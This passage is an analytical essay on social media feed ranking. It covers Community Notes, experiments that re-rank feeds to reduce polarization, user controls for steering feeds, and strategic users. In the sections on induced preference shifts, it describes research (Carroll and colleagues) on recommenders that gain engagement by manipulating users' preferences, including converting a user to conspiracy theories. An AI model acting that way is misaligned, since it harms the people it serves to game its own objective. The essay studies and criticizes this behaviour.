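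Meta has gone furthest by ending professional fact-checking in the United States. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports the company's own figures of more than 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and more than 200 million Americans who saw a note in July. These figures show that many people see notes, but not what share of false posts carry one or how long notes take to appear. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

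The midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta made the change. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that notes appeared on politicians' posts, but some were not really fact-checks.

In September, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, where it still pays professional fact-checkers. Meta's oversight board, which reviews the company's content decisions, urged it to keep the fact-checkers. The board warned that notes alone are not a sufficient replacement and that relying on them could cause real-world harm, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

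## What happens when whole feeds are re-ranked to reduce division

X can keep a note hidden for hours while volunteers from both sides rate it. But a feed has to rank posts that may be only minutes old, and most posts never get a rating from anyone asked to judge them. Any likes they collect often come from followers who already agree with the author. To apply bridging to a whole feed, a platform therefore has to predict each side's approval or score the text itself.

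Mistakes also have different effects. If X wrongly withholds a note, readers still see the post unchanged, but if a feed wrongly demotes a post, people who wanted to see it may miss it.

### Democratic attitudes as a ranking objective

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, built a score for posts out of existing social science. Their method has three steps:

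1. Choose something that social scientists already know how to measure. Jia and colleagues chose anti-democratic attitudes, which political scientists divide into eight parts. These include hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship.
2. Write instructions that let people rate how far a post promotes each part.
3. Turn the instructions into prompts for a language model, add up its eight ratings, and rank posts with high totals lower.

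GPT-4's totals correlated with those of human raters at 0.75.

Researchers use a feeling thermometer to test whether such a feed changes how people feel. People rate members of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. Researchers report either this rating alone or the gap between it and the person's rating of their own party. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 35 has a gap of 40, which is about the average in the largest experiment described below.

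Jia and colleagues recruited 1,380 Democrats and Republicans, most of whom read one version of a prepared feed of political posts. Compared with people who read an engagement-based feed, those whose feed ranked anti-democratic posts lower were 0.25 SD less hostile towards the other party, and those whose feed replaced these posts with others were 0.20 SD less hostile. In a repeat with 558 people that used GPT-4's ratings of the posts, the reduction was also 0.25 SD. Neither downranking nor replacing the posts made people rate the feed worse.

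Those effects are several times larger than platforms usually see when they change a ranking. But the participants read a single, entirely political feed and could not leave it for other content.

### Changing a live feed without the platform

Researchers can test a ranking on people's real feeds with a browser extension, a small program that modifies web pages. When a participant opens X on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts X sends and passes them to the researchers' server, which scores them and returns a new order. The extension then displays the posts in that order instead of X's.

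In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method with 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. For the first three days, the extension monitored feeds without changing them. For the next seven, it changed the feeds of users assigned to a new ranking.

A language model counted how many of the same eight attitudes each political post expressed. The researchers treated posts with at least four as hostile, and these made up about 11% of participants' feeds. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched each participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

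| Effect on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, asked after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party, because warmth rose when these posts became rarer and fell when they became more common. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the margin of error around the 2.1-point rise runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The changes in emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

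The 2024 preprint found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and its data suggested that any effect would be small. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025. It found no detectable difference between the parties in how people's feelings changed.

The score measures hostility rather than approval, so this isn't bridging in the strict sense. A polite post that appeals only to Democrats would keep its place in the feed.

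Extensions don't work in phone apps, where most people use social media. Like A/B tests, they leave friends' feeds and creators' incentives unchanged. Recruitment is also expensive. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a larger experiment of this kind, Stray and colleagues contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and joined the final sample.

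### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Challenge extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. Researchers submitted ideas for new rankers, expert judges evaluated them, and the organisers tested three entries along with two rankers of their own. They randomly assigned participants to one of the five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual order.

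On most pages, the extension sent the first 50 or so posts to the server. It left advertisements and items without text where they were. The server took half a second to respond for everyone, including the control group, so that differences in loading time couldn't distort the results. The five rankers worked as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* ordered posts and comments by the average of six Perspective API scores: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
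- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* started from the same average. It then subtracted half of a score for toxic language, such as insults and threats, and half of a score for manipulative persuasion, such as fearmongering and stereotyping.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts, mainly with posts that GPT-4o judged ideologically surprising, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
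- *Diverse Approval* replaced every post about political or social issues with one that a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, expected people in both parties to value.
- *Add News* removed nothing. It inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the person's interests, until they made up as much as 15% of the feed. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

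Subtracting the negative scores can reverse an order, as these two invented posts show.

| | Bridging qualities | Manipulative persuasion | Toxicity | Score under *Uprank Bridging* | Score with *Downrank Toxic* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving personal story that blames immigrants for a crime wave | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Plain question about a tax plan | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

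Only *Diverse Approval* is bridging in the strict sense, because it alone estimates approval from groups that usually disagree. GPT-4o-mini estimated each post's approval among Republicans and among Democrats, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A post needed at least 3 on both scores, so one rated 3 and 3 would pass but one rated 5 and 2 would fail. The ranker favoured posts whose lower score was high.

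A score of 3 out of 5 is not a demanding standard, and Stray and colleagues didn't systematically check the model's guesses against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats. The replacement posts also came from a chosen list of sources, including news outlets with little political slant, civil society groups and elected politicians, so the ranker changed whom people heard from as well as how widely the posts might appeal.

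### Effects on polarization

The main measure of affective polarization combined the thermometer gap with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. By the last survey, in January 2025, participants had used the new rankings for roughly three to four months. Across all five rankers, the new rankings lowered the index by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant drop. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

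The thermometer gap alone fell by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. People seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, though neither shift was significant on its own.

In the table, bold marks effects that were significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
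|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** |
| *Add News* | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 |
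| All five, as reported | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **−0.20** | **+0.32** |

Estimated polarization was lower with all five re-ranking methods, but only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had a statistically significant effect individually. The experiment was too small to rank the five by effectiveness. The margin of error for *Diverse Approval* runs from a fall of about 0.046 SD to a rise of 0.024, so it may have reduced polarization as much as the best two or not at all.

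The one ranker in the Challenge that predicted approval from both sides had no detectable effect on polarization, though people may cite the Challenge as proof that bridging reduces it. The best results came from demoting outrage and from adding reliable news, neither of which depends on finding posts that both sides like.

### Effects on experience, time and everything else

To measure experience, Stray and colleagues asked people whether, in the previous two weeks on each platform, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. Answers were slightly worse with the new rankings, by 0.038 SD. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, enough to make a false positive fairly likely. Under a strict correction for ten tests, the worsening in experience would still be significant,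 but the fall in polarization would not.

*Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. News is often upsetting, and posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant to read. Stray and colleagues also suggest that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced ones that people valued. That can't be the full explanation, because *Diverse Approval* replaced posts in the same way and barely changed reported experience. The decline was also larger among Democrats (about 0.05 SD) than among other participants (0.015 SD). *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement of its results, adds that the rankers never went through the user testing that a commercial product would.

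*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* is the most promising of the five for a platform trying to improve both polarization and user experience. It reduced polarization without detectably worsening users' experience, and people whose feeds used it spent more time on X.

The changes in time spent were small in minutes but larger in proportion. Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and just under two on Reddit while the extension was recording. The extra 0.32 minutes on X is about a tenth of the time they spent there, and the drop on Facebook is about 7%. Stray and colleagues don't know why time on X rose, but they argue that the increase at least shows that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximize the time people spend there.

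The reported combined effect on time spent on X, 0.32 minutes, may describe only the two Perspective rankers rather than all five. The supplementary tables give almost identical effects for the five together and for those two alone, yet a simple average of the five separate effects is only 0.13 minutes. *Diverse Approval*, the strict bridging ranker, cut time on X by about half a minute a day, or roughly a sixth, so the one direct test of bridging gives X no commercial reason to adopt it.

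The experiment found no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about how much the other side supports it. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even among people who had *Add News*. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers had listed this as a secondary outcome.

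### Whether effects this small matter

Stray and colleagues compare their result with the long-term trend. The thermometer gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so a fall of 1.5 points would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. The fall sounds more impressive in these terms mainly because the gap has grown slowly, and more than 96% of the gap would remain.

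Their better argument is that a real change in ranking would have a larger effect than the experiment could measure. The extension recorded about eight and a half minutes of use a day across the three platforms, while more than half of participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. Much of that time was probably on phones or other services, where their feeds stayed the same. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, participants agreed to use X only in the browser and averaged 44 minutes a day, which may be one reason why one week was enough to detect an effect.

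Stray and colleagues also expect changes to spread between people, since less polarized people tend to share less polarizing material, and they expect creators to adapt. Both expectations are reasonable, but no experiment with an extension can test them.

They also argue that re-ranking could have a more lasting effect. Other attempts to reduce polarization, such as showing people an advertisement or arranging a conversation, lower the thermometer gap by 5.4 points on average, but the effect tends to fade and someone has to reach each person individually. A platform can change its ranking for everyone at once and leave it in place.

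A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the benefit matters. People care about affective polarization largely because they fear it leads to violence or weakens democracy, and the Challenge found no change in support for violence. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars see little evidence for that link. If people feel a degree or two warmer towards the other side but nothing else changes, it's hard to justify making their feeds less pleasant.

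The result may also depend on X. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the rankings changed, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, which was not significant. This group provided about half of the survey answers, so the estimate is less precise, but an effect on Facebook and Reddit remains unproven.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, and suggest that the research may be producing replicable results. However, the 2.1 points are a rise in warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 points are a fall in the gap between warmth towards people's own party and the other, and part of that fall comes from people cooling towards their own side. The experiments agree on the direction of the effect but not yet on its size. The agreement is encouraging because three months of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had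 produced no detectable change. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* rates the evidence for promoting civil posts as "Emergent".

Feeds have also changed since these experiments. Meta said in a court filing that people spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram on posts from friends and followed accounts, according to Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026). Most of the rest goes to recommended videos. The rankers in these experiments scored text, so the results may not apply to a feed of short videos.

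### Tests by the platforms themselves

No platform seems to have published a test of bridging in its main feed. Facebook's leaked test of diverse approval covered comments. X has come closest, with a pilot begun in June 2025 that collects people's opinions instead of predicting them. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that some Community Notes contributors see a prompt on ordinary posts whose early likes fit certain patterns. X asks them to rate the post and say, for example, whether it's funny or helps unify people on a polarizing subject. It plans to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like.

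X's pilot could supply the ratings from opposed groups that feeds usually lack, and X has already estimated the contributors' viewpoints from their past ratings of notes. But a few volunteers can rate only a small share of what people post, so X would still need to predict ratings for the rest. The ratings also don't affect how many people see a post. Social Media Today reported that X said only that they might one day help "spotlight" posts liked by people who normally disagree. In July 2025 the pilot still involved a small, random group of contributors, according to The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*. X doesn't appear to have published any results since.

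Users may get such rankings sooner by choosing them. Stanford University (2025) presented the extension by Piccardi and colleagues partly as a way to give people more control over their feeds. MySky, a custom feed on Bluesky, ranks posts partly by whether they seem constructive. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August. MySky's test of constructiveness allows anger and strong disagreement if they help people relate to one another across a difference.

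Everyone who uses MySky asked for a less divisive feed, so the objection that nobody asked for one doesn't apply. But because people have to opt in, many of those who most enjoy attacks on the other party probably don't use it.

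## Whether steering can keep a feed aligned as people's wants change

Someone who chose MySky in August asked for a constructive feed, but may want something different by spring. Steering keeps a feed aligned with its user only if four things are true:

1. People can say what they want.
2. The system acts on what they say.
3. What they said stays true, or they revise it when it stops being true.
4. The system does not itself shape what they say.

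People can often say what they want. MovieLens members, for example, forecast their own film ratings more accurately than trained recommenders did. Meta's randomised test of CLEAR showed that systems can also act on requests, at least for topics. There is much less evidence that requests stay up to date or are the user's own.

### Requests that expire and requests that last

Meta has built both kinds of request. When it introduced Dear Algo on Threads, Meta said requests last three days because what matters to a person can change quickly. Its examples were wanting more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a TV show the user hasn't caught up on. In June it added Your Algo, which keeps requests private and lets the user choose whether each one lasts one, three or seven days, according to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026). Facebook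 similarly has a button that "snoozes" suggested posts for 30 days, according to Meta's *User Control*.

Instagram has not announced a time limit for Your Algorithm. In CLEAR, the system behind it, an interest that a user adds stays until they remove it. One edit changes the main feed, Reels and Explore together. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, updated this June), a post recommended because of a listed interest carries a label such as "From Running", which the user can tap to change the setting.

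Suppose a runner signs up for an October marathon and in May asks their feed for more posts about marathon training. In August they injure a knee, and a doctor tells them not to run for three months.

| | Training (May to August) | Injured (August to November) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request expires after seven days | The runner has to ask about 13 times | The old request soon lapses, but a request for less running lapses too | No old request to undo |
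| Request holds until edited | One request is enough | Training posts keep coming until the runner edits the list | If the runner removed running, it stays away until they add it back |

An expiring request fails during training because a busy person will forget to renew it. Its effects can also outlast it. Connor Hayes, Meta's head of Threads, said that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. After three months of watching training videos, the injured runner may therefore keep getting them even after the request expires. The runner could ask for less running, but each request would help for only a week.

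A lasting request fails after the injury, when the runner may not feel like changing settings. The label helps by offering the edit when an unwelcome post appears, but the runner still has to see that post first. Neither rule handles the runner's most likely wish, which is to see knee exercises instead of race preparation.

Hayes said the three-day limit might change once his team worked out the ideal length. There may be no single ideal length, since a basketball game lasts an evening and marathon training lasts months. The person making the request usually knows how long it should apply, so a better design would let them set the end date, such as race day. That still wouldn't account for unplanned changes, such as an injury during training.

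### When behaviour should count against an instruction

The runner will probably start skipping training videos after the injury. A system could treat the skips as evidence that the request is out of date, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the request was for.

The runner can be compared with someone who has blocked gambling content because they are trying to give up betting. Suppose, using invented figures, that each instruction initially has a 10% chance of being out of date, and the system then observes five actions in a row that go against it.

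| | Chance of each action if the instruction still holds | Chance if it is out of date | Chance it is out of date after five actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner skips a training video | 30% | 80% | 94% |
| Bettor watches a gambling video | 60% | 80% | 32% |

The calculation starts with odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by the ratio of the two chances once for each action. Five skips are strong evidence about the runner because people who want training videos usually watch them. Five gambling videos are weak evidence about the bettor, who asked for the block because they watch such videos against their own judgement. The calculation exaggerates both results because it treats the five actions as independent, when one bad evening could produce all five.

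Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If the feed wrongly drops marathon videos, the runner misses some advice. If it wrongly lifts the block, it may help restart a habit the person was trying to break. So when someone asks for more of something but keeps skipping it, the feed can fairly show less of it and ask whether they still want it. But when someone asks to be kept away from something, watching it shouldn't cancel the request. The system could ask whether they still want the block, but not straight after a gambling video, when they are most likely to answer on impulse.

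### How a system can succeed by changing the user

People's wants can change for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as an injury. A feed can also change what people want, and platforms' measures of success can favor feeds that do.

A recommender can raise engagement by finding posts that fit a person's interests better, or by shifting those interests towards something easier to supply, perhaps because more posts exist on the subject or because people who care about it click more predictably. This shift can happen without any engineer intending it. A system that learns by trial and error which sequences of posts produce the most engagement over months will repeat whatever works, and nobody can tell from the engagement total alone whether it satisfied a user's interests or changed them.

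Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to detect such changes before a platform launches a new ranking. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to estimate how people's preferences develop. They then use it to simulate how the same people's preferences would change under the new ranking, and compare the result with a baseline they consider safe. The baseline is either no change or the change that random recommendations would produce, which approximates how preferences would change without a recommender.

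They tested the idea on simulated users by comparing a recommender that considers only the next choice with one trained for long-term engagement. They also trained a third version, rewarding it for choices that users would have valued under their original preferences and under the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations. Higher numbers in the table mean users got more value from what they picked.

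| Preferences used to judge the value | Next choice only | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with credit for safe changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest when measured by the preferences users had at the time, because it had shifted those preferences toward ones it could satisfy. Measured by users' original preferences, the items they now chose had a slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but by less.

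The correction worked, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, and platforms celebrate gains of a small fraction of one percent. They also built the simulation so that shifting users would raise engagement, with simulated people who drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold. It therefore shows how the mechanism works, but not how often it operates on real platforms, which nobody had measured when the paper appeared. Random recommendations are also an odd model of natural life, because they leave out influences such as the friends and doctors who lead most new runners to take up running.

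This influence can also shape what users explicitly ask for. Social Media Today reports that Instagram fills in a user's list of topics from their past activity before asking them to edit it. If months of recommendations have turned a casual jogger into someone who watches reviews of expensive shoes, the list will include running shoes, and the jogger will probably confirm that interest. Users gave high ratings to the interests CLEAR inferred, but we can't tell from those ratings how many of the interests the feed helped create.

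### Which self should decide

A feed that serves whatever a person now wants may go against what they wanted earlier. In one example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice has health problems and tells an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant can't follow either request without overruling the other.

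A second example concerns a recommender that can show Bob conspiracy theories. He now wants never to see them, even if he comes to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would always want to see them. The first exposure converts him and scores −100 by his present values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. The total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three. A system that scores each exposure by Bob's values at the time and maximizes the total will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

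Standard models of decision-making use a single reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a value. Carroll and colleagues let this function change with the person's state of mind, and let the system's actions affect that change. A designer then has to specify whose judgement counts, and the paper compares eight answers.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
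| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier self, so any influence is fine if it leaves them content |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old wishes |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
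| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Still allows some influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version, none of whom may end up worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

A feed that follows an instruction until the user edits it keeps serving what the user wanted when they wrote it, even if they now want something else. This can go wrong even when the user was sincere. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry, which he will then hate. The assistant is doing well by his original values, but he is miserable.

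Letting people edit their instructions solves Derek's problem, because he can tell the assistant to stop, but it doesn't solve Bob's. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he will keep them in his settings even when he reviews them. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining a system on fresh preferences has the same problem, because a person whose wishes are locked in may just express them again.

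One response is to discount any preference that the system caused, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence most people would welcome. The numbers could stay the same if the example used opera, which someone dislikes until they have heard enough of it, instead of conspiracy theories. Telling the two cases apart requires judging how the change came about and whether it was good for the person, and the recommender's data contain neither piece of information.

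Carroll and colleagues suspect that no single definition of the best outcome will work, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. For most feeds, this optimism seems justified. Nobody thinks the runner's requests from last May should override what they want now that they are injured, because an accident changed their circumstances and they would have wanted the same change to their feed had they foreseen the injury. Cases are difficult when the feed is a likely cause of the change in what someone wants and they would have objected to that change beforehand. A platform could at least look for these cases by keeping a dated record of what each person asked for, occasionally showing it to them and pointing out where their feed has moved away from it.

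### Users who train their feeds

People also influence the system. Those who know that it learns from their clicks may click differently, so that their behaviour no longer shows what they like.

Suppose someone whose feed is mostly woodworking sees a comedy clip they would enjoy. Watching it is worth one unit to them, but they believe the system will respond by replacing four of their next woodworking posts, worth one unit each, with comedy clips worth half a unit each. They would gain one unit and lose two, so they scroll past. This user is strategic because they consider what the system will do next, whereas a naive user watches whatever they like at the time. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) works out a similar case in which the user and the platform both do better when the user is strategic.

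*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real people do this. The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told half that they would get personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's tastes. Everyone first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, participants read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The descriptions did not affect which songs the player chose.

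Participants who read that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly tracked listening time. The promise of personal recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure. This fits better with people trying to improve their recommendations than with two other possible explanations, that mentioning a button reminded them to press it or that they wanted to please the researchers.

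In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did something similar on the platforms they use. Some ignored songs or posts they liked to avoid getting too many of the same kind. Others browsed in a private window or kept separate accounts for different moods. The experiment is good evidence that people adapt when someone tells them how an algorithm works. On a real platform they have to guess, and a wrong guess could make their feed worse.

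The platform also has a problem, because it collects data on how people behave under its current ranking. If it changes the ranking, people may use the like button differently, which would make predictions based on their old likes inaccurate. Some users may also be worse affected than others. According to Cen and colleagues, the model in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows that strategic users can end up exaggerating how they differ from people with other tastes, and that this affects minorities in particular. For example, someone with unusual taste in music might avoid playing a hit they enjoy for fear that the system will group them with the majority.

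Explicit controls should reduce the need for all this. If the woodworker could watch the comedy clip and tell the system not to learn from it, they would have no reason to scroll past. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) similarly argues that people will put less effort into manipulating a system if they can state their preferences and the system explains its choices. It also predicts that few users will behave strategically, which is hard to reconcile with the survey by Cen and colleagues.

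A control removes the incentive to click strategically only if it changes how the system interprets clicks. Dear Algo doesn't fully do this, given what Hayes said about engagement. Someone who wants marathon posts for one weekend still has to avoid engaging with too many of them. People can also be strategic in what they ask for. A user who wants a little less politics may ask for none, expecting the system to respond weakly, and then miss election news if it responds in full. Cen and colleagues' music player would be a good place to test whether a control can stop strategic clicking. Researchers could give some participants a button for "I like this, but don't learn from it" and check whether they stop hiding what they enjoy.

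### Learning from when people come back

Clicks can be impulsive or strategic, and instructions can go out of date, so a platform might look for a signal that is harder to distort. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring lasting value from when people return to the platform. It models these returns with a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen. The title refers to psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), which resembles the split between the impulsive and reflective selves.

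Timing could help. Suppose a gripping clip makes someone open the app an extra 0.5 times that day and has no effect afterwards, while a useful training video adds 0.1 visits a day for 20 days. The clip looks five times as valuable on the first day, but over the 20 days the video brings two extra visits and the clip half of one. A model that separates short bursts from lasting rises would rank the video higher without any input from the user.

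*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a related model. People visit more often when they get more from each item than a natural rate of decay takes away, and less often when they get less. With this rule alone, visits to a good recommender would grow more frequent without limit, so the model also includes an interest level that falls with extended use. Users can then visit less often because they have had enough for now, even if every recommendation was good.

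Like survey answers about returning, return times can reflect habit as well as benefit. People also see hundreds of posts before a return visit, and they may come back because a friend messaged them. The injured runner might keep opening the app every day for the people in their running club while disliking nearly everything the feed recommends.

Judging a feed by visits over weeks or months also makes the recommender plan further ahead, which affects how much it can influence people. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues found that no planning period is safe. A longer one can reveal that clickbait erodes users' trust in a platform, which is one reason YouTube explored longer periods. But it also lets the system change people slowly and gives it time to benefit from doing so. For example, Bob is safe from a recommender that plans two steps ahead but not from one that plans three.

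### How long the trials last

Most tests of steering and re-ranking are too short to detect any of these problems. The film enthusiasts had eight minutes to try written requests, and even the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted only three to four months, about long enough to cover the runner's training. Neither study checked whether an old request still suited the person who had made it.

Platforms can run longer tests, as Facebook did with its two-year test of low-quality material. A similar test of steering would ask people every few months whether they still wanted what they had asked for earlier. It would also need a second group, with recommendations from a different system, to measure how the feed influences people's requests. If both groups started with the same interests but each gradually began to ask for whatever its own feed supplied most easily, their requests would be poor evidence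 of what they had originally wanted.
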